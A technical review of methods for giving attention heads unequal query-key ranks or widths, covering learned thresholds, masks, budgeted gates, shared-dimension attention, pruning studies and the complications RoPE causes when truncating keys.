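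STAR-KV also did well on other models. The averages below cover six common-sense tasks. Palu whitens key and value projections separately.

| Model | Uncompressed | STAR-KV, 60% removed | STAR-KV, 75% removed | Palu, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-7B | 61.53 | 61.53 | 60.49 | 58.49 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 65.05 | 64.34 | 62.73 | 62.60 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 67.87 | 65.42 | 64.15 | 64.31 |

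A later test in *BELT*, a rival paper, gave a very different result. The test used LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the key and value directions fixed, and changed only the ranks. The uncompressed model averages 68.77.

| How the ranks were set | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 65.84 | 53.20 |
| Layer-by-layer search | 66.91 | 57.81 |
| STAR-KV's thresholds | 63.33 | 51.90 |
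| BELT | 67.81 | 63.37 |

Here STAR-KV's thresholds did worse than equal ranks. This is the cleaner test of rank allocation because every row uses the same directions. But STAR-KV is designed to train the model's weights along with the thresholds, which this test didn't do. The thresholds were also applied to BELT's data-weighted singular values, whose scale may not suit settings tuned for W_K.

*BELT*'s rerun of the complete STAR-KV method also fell short of the original results. *BELT* reports a score of 62.14 with half the cache removed, or 63.03 with extra fine-tuning, while Bhatnagar and colleagues report 66.43 for the same model with 60% removed. The two papers' uncompressed scores are nearly identical, so the difference probably comes from the training setup. Much of STAR-KV's accuracy may come from training the weights to compensate for the compression, and less from the ranks themselves,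 which would be consistent with both papers.

### Whether the thresholds all end up the same

*BELT* also offers an explanation for the poor result, namely that STAR-KV's thresholds bunch together. When training has settled, the two parts of the loss must pull equally hard on every threshold, so

g_i = γ e^(−α_i)

where g_i is the slope of the distillation loss with respect to α_i. It follows that the gap between the highest and lowest thresholds equals the logarithm of the largest slope divided by the smallest. If one head's slope is ten times another's, its threshold is only 2.3 lower.

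The paper's algebra is right, but its numerical conclusion is wrong. The paper states that the slopes differ from their mean by at most 50% to 72%, and that this limits the gap to about 0.1. The formula gives limits of log(1.5/0.5) = 1.1 for 50% and log(1.72/0.28) = 1.8 for 72%. A gap of 1.1 can change a head's rank. On a head with singular values 8, 2, 1 and 1, a threshold of 0.5 gives rank 4 and a threshold of 1.6 gives rank 2.

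Equal thresholds could still give heads different ranks, as the paper acknowledges, because heads have different singular values. A shared threshold would amount to the global selection by squared error described earlier, without the information about each head's importance that training was supposed to add.

### Learned masks on singular values

*Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (Sundrani, Tudisco and Minervini, 2025) introduces LLRC (Learning to Low-Rank Compress), which trains a relaxed binary mask over the singular values of every weight matrix and freezes all other weights. The mask parameter w starts at values ranging from 3 for the smallest singular value to 6 for the largest, so the smallest is initially kept in about 95% of training steps and the largest in almost all of them.

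The loss combines three terms. The first compares the compressed model's hidden vectors with the original's, in the middle layer and just before the output. The second is the average of all the w's, which pushes gates towards closing and is switched off once the model reaches the target size. The third adds up the differences between neighbouring gates, so a mask of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 gives 1 and a mask of 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 gives 3. This encourages the mask to keep a block of neighbouring modes without forcing it to keep the largest ones. After training, a mode stays if its w is above zero.

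Sundrani and colleagues compare LLRC with compressing every matrix equally, a search that measures one matrix at a time, and ARS, an earlier method in which a recurrent network produces the masks. The table gives accuracy for Llama-2-7B with 20% of the parameters removed.

| Method | NQ-Open | MMLU | BoolQ | PIQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 26.0 | 41.3 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 31.4 |
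| Equal | 0.5 | 23.7 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 20.8 |
| Search | 9.3 | 28.1 | 71.6 | 71.2 | 28.2 |
| ARS | 0.9 | 23.0 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 19.8 |
| LLRC | 13.5 | 29.3 | 71.4 | 75.1 | 32.8 |

Learning the ranks doesn't always work better than searching for them, since ARS scored about as badly as equal compression, though this comparison omits the fine-tuning that normally follows ARS. LLRC's advantage also varies between models. On Llama-3-8B, again with 20% removed, it scored 13 points higher than equal compression on PIQA but 9.5 points lower on BoolQ.

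Letting the mask choose any set of modes worked better than restricting it to the largest ones. With 20% removed from Llama-2-7B, it did better on all five datasets. This supports the earlier evidence that a singular value's size is only a rough guide to how much its mode matters to the model.

LLRC assigns one rank to each whole projection matrix, which contains many heads. The query and key projections were among the most heavily compressed in every model, but the results don't show which heads lost modes. A per-head version would put a mask on the modes of each M_h. In a head without RoPE, even a small cut would save something, because each removed mode removes one column from both W_Q and W_K. By contrast, factoring a square matrix into two thin ones saves nothing unless the rank falls below half of full rank.

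### BELT: learning the division of a fixed budget

In STAR-KV and LLRC, the total rank depends on how long a penalty acts and how strong it is. *BELT* fixes the total instead. Each key or value head i has one trainable score s_i, and its j-th mode gets the score s_i − j. The gate of that mode is

g = sigmoid((s_i − j − α)/τ)

where τ is a temperature and α is a cut-off shared by the whole model. At each step, the method solves for the α at which the gates add up to the budget. The first mode of every head is exempt and always stays. A mode's gate is half open when j equals s_i − α, so s_i − α is in effect the head's rank.

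Take two heads with four modes each and a budget of four. Both first modes stay, which leaves two modes to assign. If the scores are s_1 = 0 and s_2 = 2, and τ = 0.5, the cut-off is about −1.29 and the gates are:

| Head | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 2.77 |

The final hard selection keeps the highest-scoring modes, which gives ranks 1 and 3. If training raises s_1 slightly, the first head's gates open, the common cut-off rises, and other gates close by the same total amount. No sparsity penalty is needed, because one head can gain rank only if another loses it.

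BELT trains only these scores, using distillation. A model with 32 layers, each with eight key heads and eight value heads, has 512 of them. BELT computes the directions beforehand with a data-weighted SVD and keeps them frozen during training. The weighting is meant to preserve each head's attention weights instead of its raw attention scores, so BELT doesn't use rank on score changes that softmax cancels.

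At 70% compression, BELT's ranks beat equal ranks by 10.17 points in the experiment on fixed directions. Part of this gain comes from shifting rank from keys to values, since keys received only about 41% of the total. With only the keys compressed, to 39% of their coordinates, *BELT* reports an average accuracy of 68.72, compared with 68.77 for the uncompressed model. With the keys cut to 25%, or about 32 of 128 coordinates per head, accuracy was 66.83. Compressing only the values, in the model from the 70% setting, gave 65.54, even though this removed less of the cache than cutting the keys to 25%.

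These results suggest that trained key heads can lose well over half their rank with little effect on performance, if the method uses data to choose which directions to keep. They don't show how much unequal ranks among key heads contributed, because BELT, too, lacks a baseline that divides each layer's total rank equally among its heads.

Using one score per head makes BELT simple to train, but it means BELT always keeps the modes it ranks strongest in each head. Unlike LLRC, it can't skip a large but useless mode.

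### ARD-LoRA and the rounding step

Shinwari and Usama (2025), in *ARD-LoRA*, learn the rank of each head's LoRA update, not the rank of M_h. Each head has a trainable factor α, starting at 1, and its rank is

r = max(1, ⌊16α⌋)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The loss adds a penalty on the size of the factors and another on how much they change from one step to the next.

Rounding down brings back the staircase problem. With α = 0.70, 16α is 11.2 and the rank is 11. A small change in α leaves the rank at 11, so the task loss has zero gradient with respect to α. The penalty on size still lowers α, but it lowers every positive α equally, so it couldn't give different heads different ranks. Shinwari and Usama include a task gradient for α in their update rule without explaining how that gradient passes through the rounding step.

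A straight-through estimate could treat r as 16α in the backward pass, but r only sets how many columns the matrices have, so we must also define how the loss changes with r. One solution is to include the last column partially. When 16α = 11.2, the first eleven columns have a gate of 1 and the twelfth has a gate of 0.2, and the gradient for α comes from the twelfth. BELT's sigmoid gates serve the same purpose with a smoother boundary.

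The main results are for LLAMA-3.1-70B:

| Version | MMLU | BigBench-Hard | GSM8K | Trainable parameters | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rank 16 | 70.8 | 67.9 | 81.6 | 0.94% | 30 GB |
| Learned ranks | 70.7 | 67.8 | 81.6 | 0.32% | 22 GB |

The learned ranks don't improve accuracy, but they cut the number of trainable parameters by two-thirds, to 0.32% of the total. To credit this to unequal ranks, one would need to compare against a uniform version that also trains 0.32%, which means a rank of about 5. The closest available comparison is ordinary LoRA with rank 8, which trained 0.47% of the parameters and scored 67.5 on MMLU.

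The reported ranks also conflict. The parameter count implies an average of about 5.4. Shinwari and Usama give an average of about 2.25 in one place, but elsewhere they give layer averages of 0.6 to 1.8 times 16, or roughly 10 to 29. They also report that the ranks settle around step 1,000, which the learning rate for α makes doubtful. That rate is 0.00005, and their optimiser, AdamW, rarely moves a number by much more than its learning rate in one step. A factor could therefore change by only about 0.05 in 1,000 steps, far too little to reach 0.6 or 1.8. Until someone reproduces these results, they are weak evidence for per-head ranks.

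### Ranks that change with the input

All these methods choose the ranks once. A variant uses a small network to set the gates separately for each prompt or token. This network can be trained with the same relaxations. Adapting the ranks to the input may help, since Lee found that a single passage uses far fewer directions than the weights contain, and Zhu and colleagues found that the importance of weaker components varies between datasets.

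Reinforcement learning avoids the gradient problem altogether. A policy assigns a probability to each possible rank, picks one at random, and runs the model with a genuine hard cut. It then receives a reward, such as the negative of the loss minus a charge for each mode. Training raises the probability of choices that earn more than a baseline:

change in the policy ∝ (reward − baseline) × gradient of log(probability of the chosen rank)

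Suppose rank 16 gives a loss of 2.30, rank 64 gives 2.25, and the penalty is 0.002 per mode. The reward is the negative of loss plus penalty, so it is −2.332 for rank 16 and −2.378 for rank 64. With the average of the two as the baseline, training makes the policy more likely to choose rank 16, without differentiating the loss with respect to rank.

The drawback is that the training signal is noisy. If the policy picks ranks for 256 key heads and gets a single reward, that reward gives little indication of which choices helped. The policy would therefore need many more runs than a method that computes a separate gradient for every gate.

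Adapting ranks to the input also complicates storage, because a model must choose a cached key's rank before the later queries that read it are computed. If it discards a mode that a later query needs, it must recompute the key to recover that mode. Choosing the rank for each query avoids this but keeps the full key in memory, so it reduces only the reading and the computation. *BELT* mentions TALE, an existing cache method whose ranks adapt to the token. The fair baseline for any such method is fixed per-head ranks with the same average, because a comparison with equal ranks across heads can't separate the effect of adapting to the input from the effect of differences between heads.

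### How training goes wrong

In STAR-KV, a head collapses to rank zero if α rises above the head's largest singular value. Every mode is then switched off and the slope of the distillation loss is exactly zero, while the compression term keeps pushing α up, so the head can't recover. The top mode shrinks gradually as α approaches its singular value, which normally gives warning before the collapse, but a head that seemed unimportant on the training data can still collapse. This is harmless if the head attended almost uniformly, so one should check its original attention pattern before deciding whether to intervene. Reserving the first mode, as BELT does, prevents the collapse. STAR-KV could instead cap α just below the head's largest singular value.

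Gates can also shrink without reaching zero. Under a penalty on g², the pull towards zero weakens as g gets smaller, so a gate might settle at 0.1. The hard cut then either deletes a mode that the model still uses or makes it ten times as strong as it was in training. A relaxed mask has the same problem when w is near zero. A mode with w = 0.1 is on in about 52% of training steps but always on in the final model.

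Gates left between 0 and 1 show up in a histogram of gate values, and they also cause a jump in the loss when the hard cut replaces the soft gates. Lowering the temperature or raising the sharpness during training pushes gates towards 0 or 1. A penalty proportional to the gate value g pushes g down with the same strength however small g gets, and gates close completely if each update subtracts a fixed amount and stops at zero. A short round of training after the cut can undo the remaining increase in loss.

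If the other weights are also being trained, rescaling them can lower the penalty without changing the attention scores. For example, halving a gate and doubling the matching column of W_Q leaves the scores unchanged but halves the penalty. Similarly, in STAR-KV, multiplying a head's W_K and its threshold α by 10 and dividing its W_Q by 10 keeps the same modes, but if α starts at 1.5, the penalty e^(−α) falls from 0.22 to 0.0000003. Bhatnagar and colleagues limit this rescaling by giving the weights a learning rate 500 times lower than the thresholds'.

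The sign of this problem is that the penalty falls but the number of retained modes doesn't, usually while weights elsewhere grow. Freezing the weights, as LLRC and BELT do, prevents it. If the weights must train, one can keep the directions at length 1, which AdaLoRA's extra penalty partly does, or control the number of modes directly.

Results can also change with the random seed, which can affect the order of the data or the noise in a relaxed mask. With a different seed, STAR-KV's average on LongChat-7B with 60% of the cache removed fell from 61.53 to 61.15, and its score on RULER with 4K-token texts rose from 88.26 to 88.71. Changing γ from 0.1 to 0.01 or 1 moved the common-sense average by at most 0.25. These differences are small compared with STAR-KV's lead over Palu but larger than the 0.1-point gap in ARD-LoRA's MMLU scores.

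Learned ranks can differ between training runs even when accuracy doesn't. If two heads do the same job, training may cut either one without changing how well the model works. This matters little for saving memory but a lot for interpreting a head's rank. Bhatnagar and colleagues compared the ranks learned from different text collections and found that a key head's rank changed by only about 1.6 out of 128 on average. This is encouraging, but the agreement could partly reflect the fixed singular values of W_K, since nearly equal thresholds would produce similar ranks whatever the text. A stricter test would train several times with different seeds and check whether each head's ranks agree more closely across runs than those from a single shared threshold.

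## Training attention with heads of unequal width

The methods described so far start from a trained model whose heads all have the same width. Other methods make the widths unequal before or during training, so that the rest of the network adapts to them. These methods either give each head its own width or have all heads in a layer share a pool of query-key dimensions, which each head weights differently.

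### A common pool of dimensions

Cordonnier and colleagues proposed the pooled design, which they call collaborative attention. All the heads in a layer use the same query matrix and the same key matrix, each with D columns. Each head h also has a mixing vector m_h, a list of D trained numbers. If p_j and s_j are column j of the query and key matrices, the head's score for tokens a and b, before scaling, is

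m_h1 (x_a · p_1)(x_b · s_1) + … + m_hD (x_a · p_D)(x_b · s_D)

This expression for M_h resembles the sum of singular modes, with the entries of m_h in place of the singular values. But all heads use the same pairs of directions, the directions needn't be perpendicular, and the entries of m_h can be negative. If an entry is zero, the corresponding pair contributes nothing to M_h, so the rank of M_h is at most the number of nonzero entries.

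Ordinary attention is the special case where each mixing vector has ones in the head's own block and zeros elsewhere. The table shows this for two heads and D = 4, along with two other designs.

| Design | Head 1 | Head 2 | Maximum ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Unequal private widths | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Shared dimensions | 2, 1, −1, 0 | 0, 1, 3, 1 | 3 and 3 |

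Sharing reduces the number of query and key weights in each layer of BERT-base, where d is 768 and each layer has 12 heads of width 64, from 1.18 million to 0.40 million when D = 256, including the mixing vectors. In a model that generates text, sharing would also shrink the key cache. The mixing vector can multiply the query instead of the key, so the cache would store one key of length 256 per token instead of twelve keys of length 64.

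The drawback is extra arithmetic, since every head's dot product now has D terms instead of 64, unless the code skips zeros. For a layer of this size and 128-token texts, Cordonnier and colleagues report that D = 256 needs 70% more operations, although inference was slightly faster (2.11 instead of 2.28 milliseconds). The increase is larger for longer texts, where computing the scores takes up more of the computation.

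### What the heads of BERT-base have in common

The idea came from Cordonnier and colleagues, who measured how much spectral energy the largest singular values hold in BERT-base. They did this for each head's M_h and for a whole layer's product W_Q W_K^T, with all the heads' projections side by side. Single heads were not low rank on average, but for the whole layer, a third of the dimensions held almost all the energy.

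If different heads use the same directions, sharing dimensions between them is better than reducing each head's rank separately. Suppose two heads have diagonal query-key matrices, M_1 with entries 4 and 1, and M_2 with entries 1 and 3. Two shared dimensions reproduce both matrices exactly, with mixing vectors (4, 1) for the first head and (1, 3) for the second. One private dimension per head uses the same total but leaves out a singular value of 1 from each matrix.

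However, the measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, because heads can cancel in the whole-layer product, M_1 + M_2 + … + M_12. For example, if M_1 = diag(1, 1) and M_2 = diag(1, −1), their sum has rank 1, but the two heads need two shared dimensions. Some concentration would also appear without training. If W_Q and W_K were 768-by-768 matrices of independent random numbers, the largest third of their product's singular values would hold about 86% of the energy. A better test is to convert a trained layer to shared dimensions and check whether it still works.

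### Converting a trained layer

The conversion uses a tensor decomposition, which extends the idea of a sum of rank-one pieces from a table to a three-way array:

1. Compute M_h for every head and stack the results into an array with one d-by-d layer per head.
2. Choose D and fit D components to the array. Each component consists of a query direction, a key direction and one weight per head.
3. Use the query directions as the columns of the shared query matrix, the key directions as the columns of the shared key matrix, and the weights as the entries of the mixing vectors.
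4. If the queries have a bias, store one extra vector per head for the part of the score that depends only on the key token.

The conversion can be exact whenever D is at least the total width of the heads, because the blocks of ones give an exact decomposition. For smaller D, no simple method like truncating an SVD gives the best fit, so the algorithm improves its fit step by step. The conversion took a few minutes for BERT-base.

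Heads that use the same subspaces may still need extra components. Suppose one head's M_h is the two-dimensional identity matrix and another's is a rotation by 90 degrees. Both act on the same two dimensions, but no two pairs of directions can reproduce both matrices, so D must be 3.

### How well shared dimensions work

The clearest test used English-to-German translation models trained from scratch with eight heads per layer. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation. The private design divides the total width equally among the heads.

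| Total query-key width | Private dimensions | Shared dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 27.40 | 27.58 |
| 256 | 27.10 | 27.41 |
| 128 | 26.89 | 27.40 |
| 64 | 26.77 | 27.31 |

With a total width of 128, a quarter of the original, the shared design matched the original model. At that width, a shared head can have a rank of up to 128, twice the original 64, while a private head is limited to 16. The experiment therefore shows that heads do better with many shared dimensions than with a few private ones, but not that some heads need only a few dimensions.

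Cordonnier and colleagues also trained a three-layer version of the image classifier DeiT-B on ImageNet. Accuracy was 68.1% at the full width of 768. At a width of 192, it was 67.5% with private dimensions and 68.0% with shared ones. Converting the full, pretrained DeiT-B without further training lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 81.6% at D = 512 and to 80.7% at D = 256.

For language understanding, they fine-tuned each model on GLUE, converted it, and fine-tuned it again. The table gives the average scores.

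| Model | Original | D = 512 | D = 384 | D = 256 | D = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.0 | – | 82.5 | 81.7 | 77.6 |
| DistilBERT | 80.0 | – | 79.1 | – | – |
| ALBERT | 85.3 | 83.1 | 77.9 | – | – |

BERT-base still lost 1.3 points at D = 256, even though that third of the dimensions held almost all the energy. Cordonnier and colleagues suspect that the heads of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, overlap less because it reuses one layer at every depth. They didn't compare the converted models with ones whose heads were truncated separately to the same total number of dimensions, so these results don't show whether sharing works better than per-head ranks.

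It is also unknown whether any heads ended up with low rank. Cordonnier and colleagues point out that a head can use more or fewer dimensions depending on how complex its attention pattern is. But the training loss had no term favoring zeros in the mixing vectors, and they don't report whether any vectors became sparse. One could measure each head's rank by rebuilding M_h from the shared matrices and computing its singular values. Counting small entries in m_h would be less reliable, since an entry can be small just because the matching columns are large.

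### Other ways of sharing

*Talking-Heads Attention* (2020) combines heads at a later stage, replacing each head's scores with a weighted sum of several heads' scores before softmax. This is like using a mixing vector whose entries are equal within each head's block, so a head must give all of another head's dimensions the same weight. With six sets of scores, increasing the number of attention patterns from six to 24 raised F1 on SQuAD from 90.51 to 90.91 and added almost no weights.

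*Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues, 2026) gives all heads in a layer a shared key matrix and adds a low-rank correction for each head. The largest model, with 6.3 billion parameters, reached a test loss of 2.288 with 45% of the KV cache of standard attention, which reached 2.319. A model with a single key head also beat standard attention at this size, with a loss of 2.304, so part of the gap may be chance.

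The corrections all have the same rank, but giving each head its own rank would be a simple extension. This wouldn't necessarily lower the rank of M_h, because the common key matrix has full width. The cache saving is also less certain with RoPE, because O'Neill and colleagues assume that rotating the short stored vector and then expanding it gives the same key as expanding it and then rotating, which is generally false.

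### Private widths that differ within a layer

A layer with eight heads of width 64 has a total query-key width of 512. Two heads of width 160 and six of width 32 would use the same number of weights, and the values could keep their width of 64. Each head should divide its scores by the square root of its own width. If every head divided by √64, the wide heads would start training with scores about 1.6 times as large as intended, and the narrow heads with scores about 0.7 times as large.

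Few published models have attention heads of unequal width. The closest match is ViT-Slim, a method for shrinking image classifiers. In *Vision Transformer Slimming* (2022), Chavan, Shen and colleagues tested it on DeiT-S, which has 12 layers with six heads each. They put a gate on each of a head's 64 dimensions and trained the gates with a sparsity penalty. After 50 epochs, they ranked all the gates together, removed the dimensions with the smallest gate values, and trained the smaller model for another 300 epochs.

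| Attention dimensions kept | Average head width | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64 | 79.90% |
| 70% | 44.8 | 80.90% |
| 60% | 38.4 | 80.63% |
| 50% | 32 | 80.10% |
| 40% | 25.6 | 79.61% |

Heads in the deepest layers ended up narrowest, and those in the middle layers kept most of their width. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, removing raw coordinates did much more damage than removing singular modes. ViT-Slim can avoid this problem because it trains the weights along with the gates, so training can move the information a head uses into fewer coordinates.

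The gain of a full point at 70% doesn't show that unequal widths help, because the smaller model had 350 more epochs of training than the original. In *Global Vision Transformer Pruning with Hessian-Aware Saliency* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2021), 300 extra epochs raised the accuracy of an unpruned DeiT-S, trained with a teacher model, from 81.2% to 81.8%. ViT-Slim also uses one gate for the query, key and value together, so a head that needs wide values must keep wide queries and keys too.

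Chavan and colleagues didn't test heads of equal width with the same total width. The closest comparison is with AutoFormer-B, which gives all heads in a layer the same width. It scored 82.4% with 54.0 million parameters, and ViT-Slim's version of DeiT-B scored the same with 52.6 million. If unequal widths within a layer helped here, the benefit was small.

Other pruning methods deliberately keep heads equal within a layer. NViT, by Yang and colleagues, lets query-key width differ only between layers. They compared this with unequal heads and found that equal heads were up to 0.3 points more accurate at the same estimated running time. But they assumed that a model with unequal heads would pad every head to the width of the largest, so the result reflects that padding more than how much width each head needs.

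In *SNP*, Shim, Yun and Choi (2024) choose which query-key coordinates to remove separately for each head, but remove the same number from every head so that all heads can run in parallel. *A Unified Pruning Framework for Vision Transformers* (2021) compares three ways of cutting a 12-head classifier's attention dimensions to a quarter. Choosing a fixed number from each group of four heads worked better than choosing freely across all heads or taking equal numbers from each head. Because the final model merges the remaining dimensions into three heads, this result is evidence about where to cut but not about running heads of different widths.

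These studies provide better evidence for reducing the width of queries and keys more than that of values. When Yang and colleagues removed three quarters of DeiT-B's query-key dimensions, accuracy fell from 83.36% to 82.64%, whereas removing three quarters of the value dimensions lowered it to 81.51%. *EfficientViT* (2023) reports the same pattern in two smaller classifiers, where pruning removed much of the query and key width but left the value width almost intact until the last few blocks.

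### Different sizes for queries, keys and values

Sigma, a language model from Microsoft, builds this difference into its design. *SIGMA* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares the average scores on nine benchmarks of models with about one billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Halving the length of the cached keys changed the average from 52.40 to 52.56 with 32 key heads, from 52.14 to 52.06 with 16, and from 51.66 to 51.92 with four. A trained layer expands the short keys before the model computes attention scores, which adds some computation.

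The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Sigma has four key heads and 16 value heads per layer, which makes its cache 37.5% smaller than it would be with 16 of each. The model also uses extra weights to compute its queries, which it doesn't need to cache. In the smaller test models, these extra weights raised the average score from 52.14 to 53.38.

Sigma gives queries, keys and values different sizes, but every head gets the same key length, whether it needs long keys or would work with very short ones. The results suggest that the average head can use shorter keys, but not that key length should differ between heads.

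### Fixing widths in advance or starting wide

Fixing the widths before training saves memory and computation from the start, but the designer has to choose them without knowing what each head will learn to do. This is less of a problem within a layer, because heads of equal width are interchangeable before training. The designer only has to decide how many wide and narrow heads the layer gets, not which function each head will have. The wide heads may then learn the functions that need the most width, but a narrow head could also learn one of these early in training and keep it.

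Even choosing how many wide heads to include is difficult, because the training loss may not reveal a bad choice. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models whose heads were all the same width (128, 256 or 512), keeping the total width fixed. They then trained the models further on long texts and tested them on 13 RULER tasks. The table gives the results for models with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged over three runs. Retrieval heads are those that pick out the relevant passage from a long text.

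| Head width | Loss after pretraining | RULER score | Retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.908 | 31.25 | 7.0 of 96 |
| 256 | 1.908 | 35.46 | 8.3 of 48 |
| 512 | 1.913 | 41.21 | 6.3 of 24 |

The RULER scores varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations of 3.6 to 7.8 points. In the three-billion-parameter model, the widest heads again did best, scoring 50.93 against 35.93 for the narrowest, with one run each. Query-key width seemed to matter most. In the smaller model, eight query heads scored 37.78 with queries and keys of width 512 and values of width 128, and 31.28 with those widths swapped.

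Since only six to eight heads did the retrieval at any width, a model with a few wide heads and many narrow ones might retrieve just as well with less computation. Tokui and colleagues didn't test this. A theoretical analysis in *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) favours many narrow heads for a fixed total width, provided their errors are not strongly correlated. It also assumes that all heads have the same width, so neither result shows how to mix widths.

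Starting with wide heads and pruning later lets one measure the heads before narrowing them, but the timing matters. In the models with heads of width 128, Tokui and colleagues found four retrieval heads after pretraining and seven after further training on long texts. Pruning between the two stages could have narrowed three heads just before they began doing retrieval, which seems to benefit from width.

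Pruning also requires training the larger model first, and the result isn't necessarily better. *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (Boya, Bandaru and colleagues, 2026) compares pruning heads with training fewer from the start, in a small four-layer classifier. Training with ten heads per layer from the start gave 82.13% accuracy on SST-2, while training with 32, pruning to ten and fine-tuning gave 81.50%. The difference was consistent across ten seeds, but the comparison covered only one task and one pruning method, and all the heads had the same width.

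A compromise is to prune one model to learn which widths work, then train a new model with those widths from scratch. Yang and colleagues did this to set widths by layer. Their pruned classifiers kept more dimensions in the middle layers, so they designed ReViT with query and key heads about twice as wide in the middle six layers as in the rest. In the small version, the widths are 40 in the middle layers and 16 elsewhere. This version scored 81.22%, compared with 81.01% for DeiT-S. At the smallest size, ReViT scored 74.20%, compared with 72.84% for DeiT.

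ReViT also changes the number of heads and the size of the feed-forward layers, so the gain may not come from query-key width. To test unequal widths within a layer, one could train a model from scratch with the widths that ViT-Slim finds and compare it with a model that has the same total width in each layer, divided equally among the heads.

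## Running a model whose heads have different ranks, and checking the result

Once the ranks are chosen, the model has to run with shorter queries and keys. RoPE, grouped-query attention and standard GPU code make this harder than the algebra of M_h suggests. Mistakes at this stage often produce no error message, so the finished model needs tests that separate the effect of the ranks from the effects of other changes.

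### How RoPE turns one matrix into many

RoPE splits a head's d_h coordinates into pairs. At position s, it rotates pair j by an angle sθ_j, where θ_j is a fixed frequency. We can write all these rotations as one matrix R_s, with a 2-by-2 block for each pair. If token a is at position s and token b at position t, the score before scaling is

(x_a W_Q R_s)(x_b W_K R_t)^T = x_a W_Q (R_s R_t^T) W_K^T x_b^T = x_a (W_Q R_D W_K^T) x_b^T

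The transpose R_t^T undoes a rotation by tθ_j, so R_s R_t^T rotates pair j by (s − t)θ_j. The head therefore has a separate interaction matrix for each distance D = s − t, and M_h is the matrix at distance zero.

A small head shows what this does to truncation. Let d = d_h = 2, so there is one pair, and let W_Q be the identity and W_K a diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1. Call token a's components x_1 and x_2, and token b's y_1 and y_2. The scores are

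- 9x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 at distance zero
- 9x_2y_1 − x_1y_2 at a distance where RoPE turns the pair by 90 degrees

The first mode of M_h holds 81/82 of the energy, or 98.8%, so almost any threshold would keep it and drop the second. The truncated score at distance zero is then 9x_1y_1, which is nearly right. At 90 degrees the truncated score is zero, because both terms of the full score at that angle include a coordinate that the truncation removed.

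There is a second problem even if we keep every mode. The SVD describes queries and keys in new coordinates, one per mode, while RoPE's pairs belong to the old ones. Let U and V hold the singular directions and Σ the singular values. If M_h has rank d_h, then W_Q = U√Σ A and W_K = V√Σ (A^(-1))^T, where A is a matrix that converts the new coordinates back to the old. The correct matrix at distance D is therefore

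U√Σ (A R_D A^(-1)) √Σ V^T

If the code rotates the new coordinates directly, it uses R_D in place of A R_D A^(-1). The two agree at distance zero but generally not at other distances. In the example, the new factors are both diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and rotating them by 90 degrees gives 3x_2y_1 − 3x_1y_2 instead of 9x_2y_1 − x_1y_2, so the head changes even though we removed nothing. In larger heads, sorting the modes by importance also puts them in slots whose frequencies are unrelated to them.

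### Does SVD-Attention avoid these problems?

Sanyal and colleagues use M_h as a proxy under RoPE. As they argue, their choice of modes doesn't depend on position, because RoPE changes neither the singular values of M_h nor the variance of the layer's inputs. But the same choice can be nearly perfect at one distance and useless at another, as the small example shows.

Their other argument is a bound on the error. If q and k are the original query and key, and q* and k* the truncated ones, the error in the score is at most

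‖q − q*‖ ‖k‖ + ‖q*‖ ‖k − k*‖

where the double bars mean length. The distance D doesn't appear because rotations preserve length. For the bound to measure truncation error, q and q* must use the same coordinates, and Sanyal and colleagues state that they do. Yet the formulas that define the method build q* in the new, singular coordinates, padded with zeros if necessary, and rotate it there. In the example with both modes kept, q is (x_1, x_2) and q* is (3x_1, x_2), so the bound is large before any truncation. It still holds, but it no longer says that a small cut causes a small error.

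Restoring the original coordinates repairs the argument. If U_r and V_r hold the retained directions, the restored projections are

W_Q' = U_r U_r^T W_Q and W_K' = V_r V_r^T W_K

They produce vectors of the full length d_h that span only r dimensions, and their product is the truncated M_h. The bound then works as intended. It is the same at every distance because it covers the worst one, but the actual error varies. In the example, the error is x_2y_2 at distance zero and 9x_2y_1 − x_1y_2 at 90 degrees.

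We can't tell from the experiments which version Sanyal and colleagues ran. Truncating the flagged layers of Llama-2-7B lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 45.30% to 44.65%. On TruthfulQA, it lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers, from 0.536 to 0.495. Sanyal and colleagues reason that a proxy that failed under rotation would have damaged flagged and unflagged layers alike, but the flagged layers may just tolerate any change better. A run with ε = 0 would settle the question, because the model shouldn't change at all if the coordinates are restored, so any loss would come from the rotation.

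### Ways to shorten keys under RoPE

One remedy is to remove whole rotary pairs. *RACE* proves that removing coordinates is compatible with RoPE if and only if both coordinates of each pair are kept or removed together. Rotating the vector (1, 0) by an angle φ gives (cos φ, sin φ), so part of it moves into the second coordinate. If that coordinate has been removed, the head loses that part.

The remaining pairs must also keep their original frequencies. With the common RoPE base of 10,000, a head of dimension 4 has pairs that rotate by 1 and 0.01 radians per token. If we keep only the slow pair and the code recalculates frequencies for a head of dimension 2, that pair rotates a hundred times too fast.

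Xin, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RAP*, show how much breaking key pairs harms a model. They removed 30% of the key and value dimensions of Llama-3-8B and briefly retrained it. Perplexity rose from 8.28 to 9.12 with RAP, which removes whole key pairs, and to 397 with KVPruner, which ignores pairs. Even when KVPruner's remaining coordinates were given their correct frequencies, its perplexity was still at least ten times as high as RAP's.

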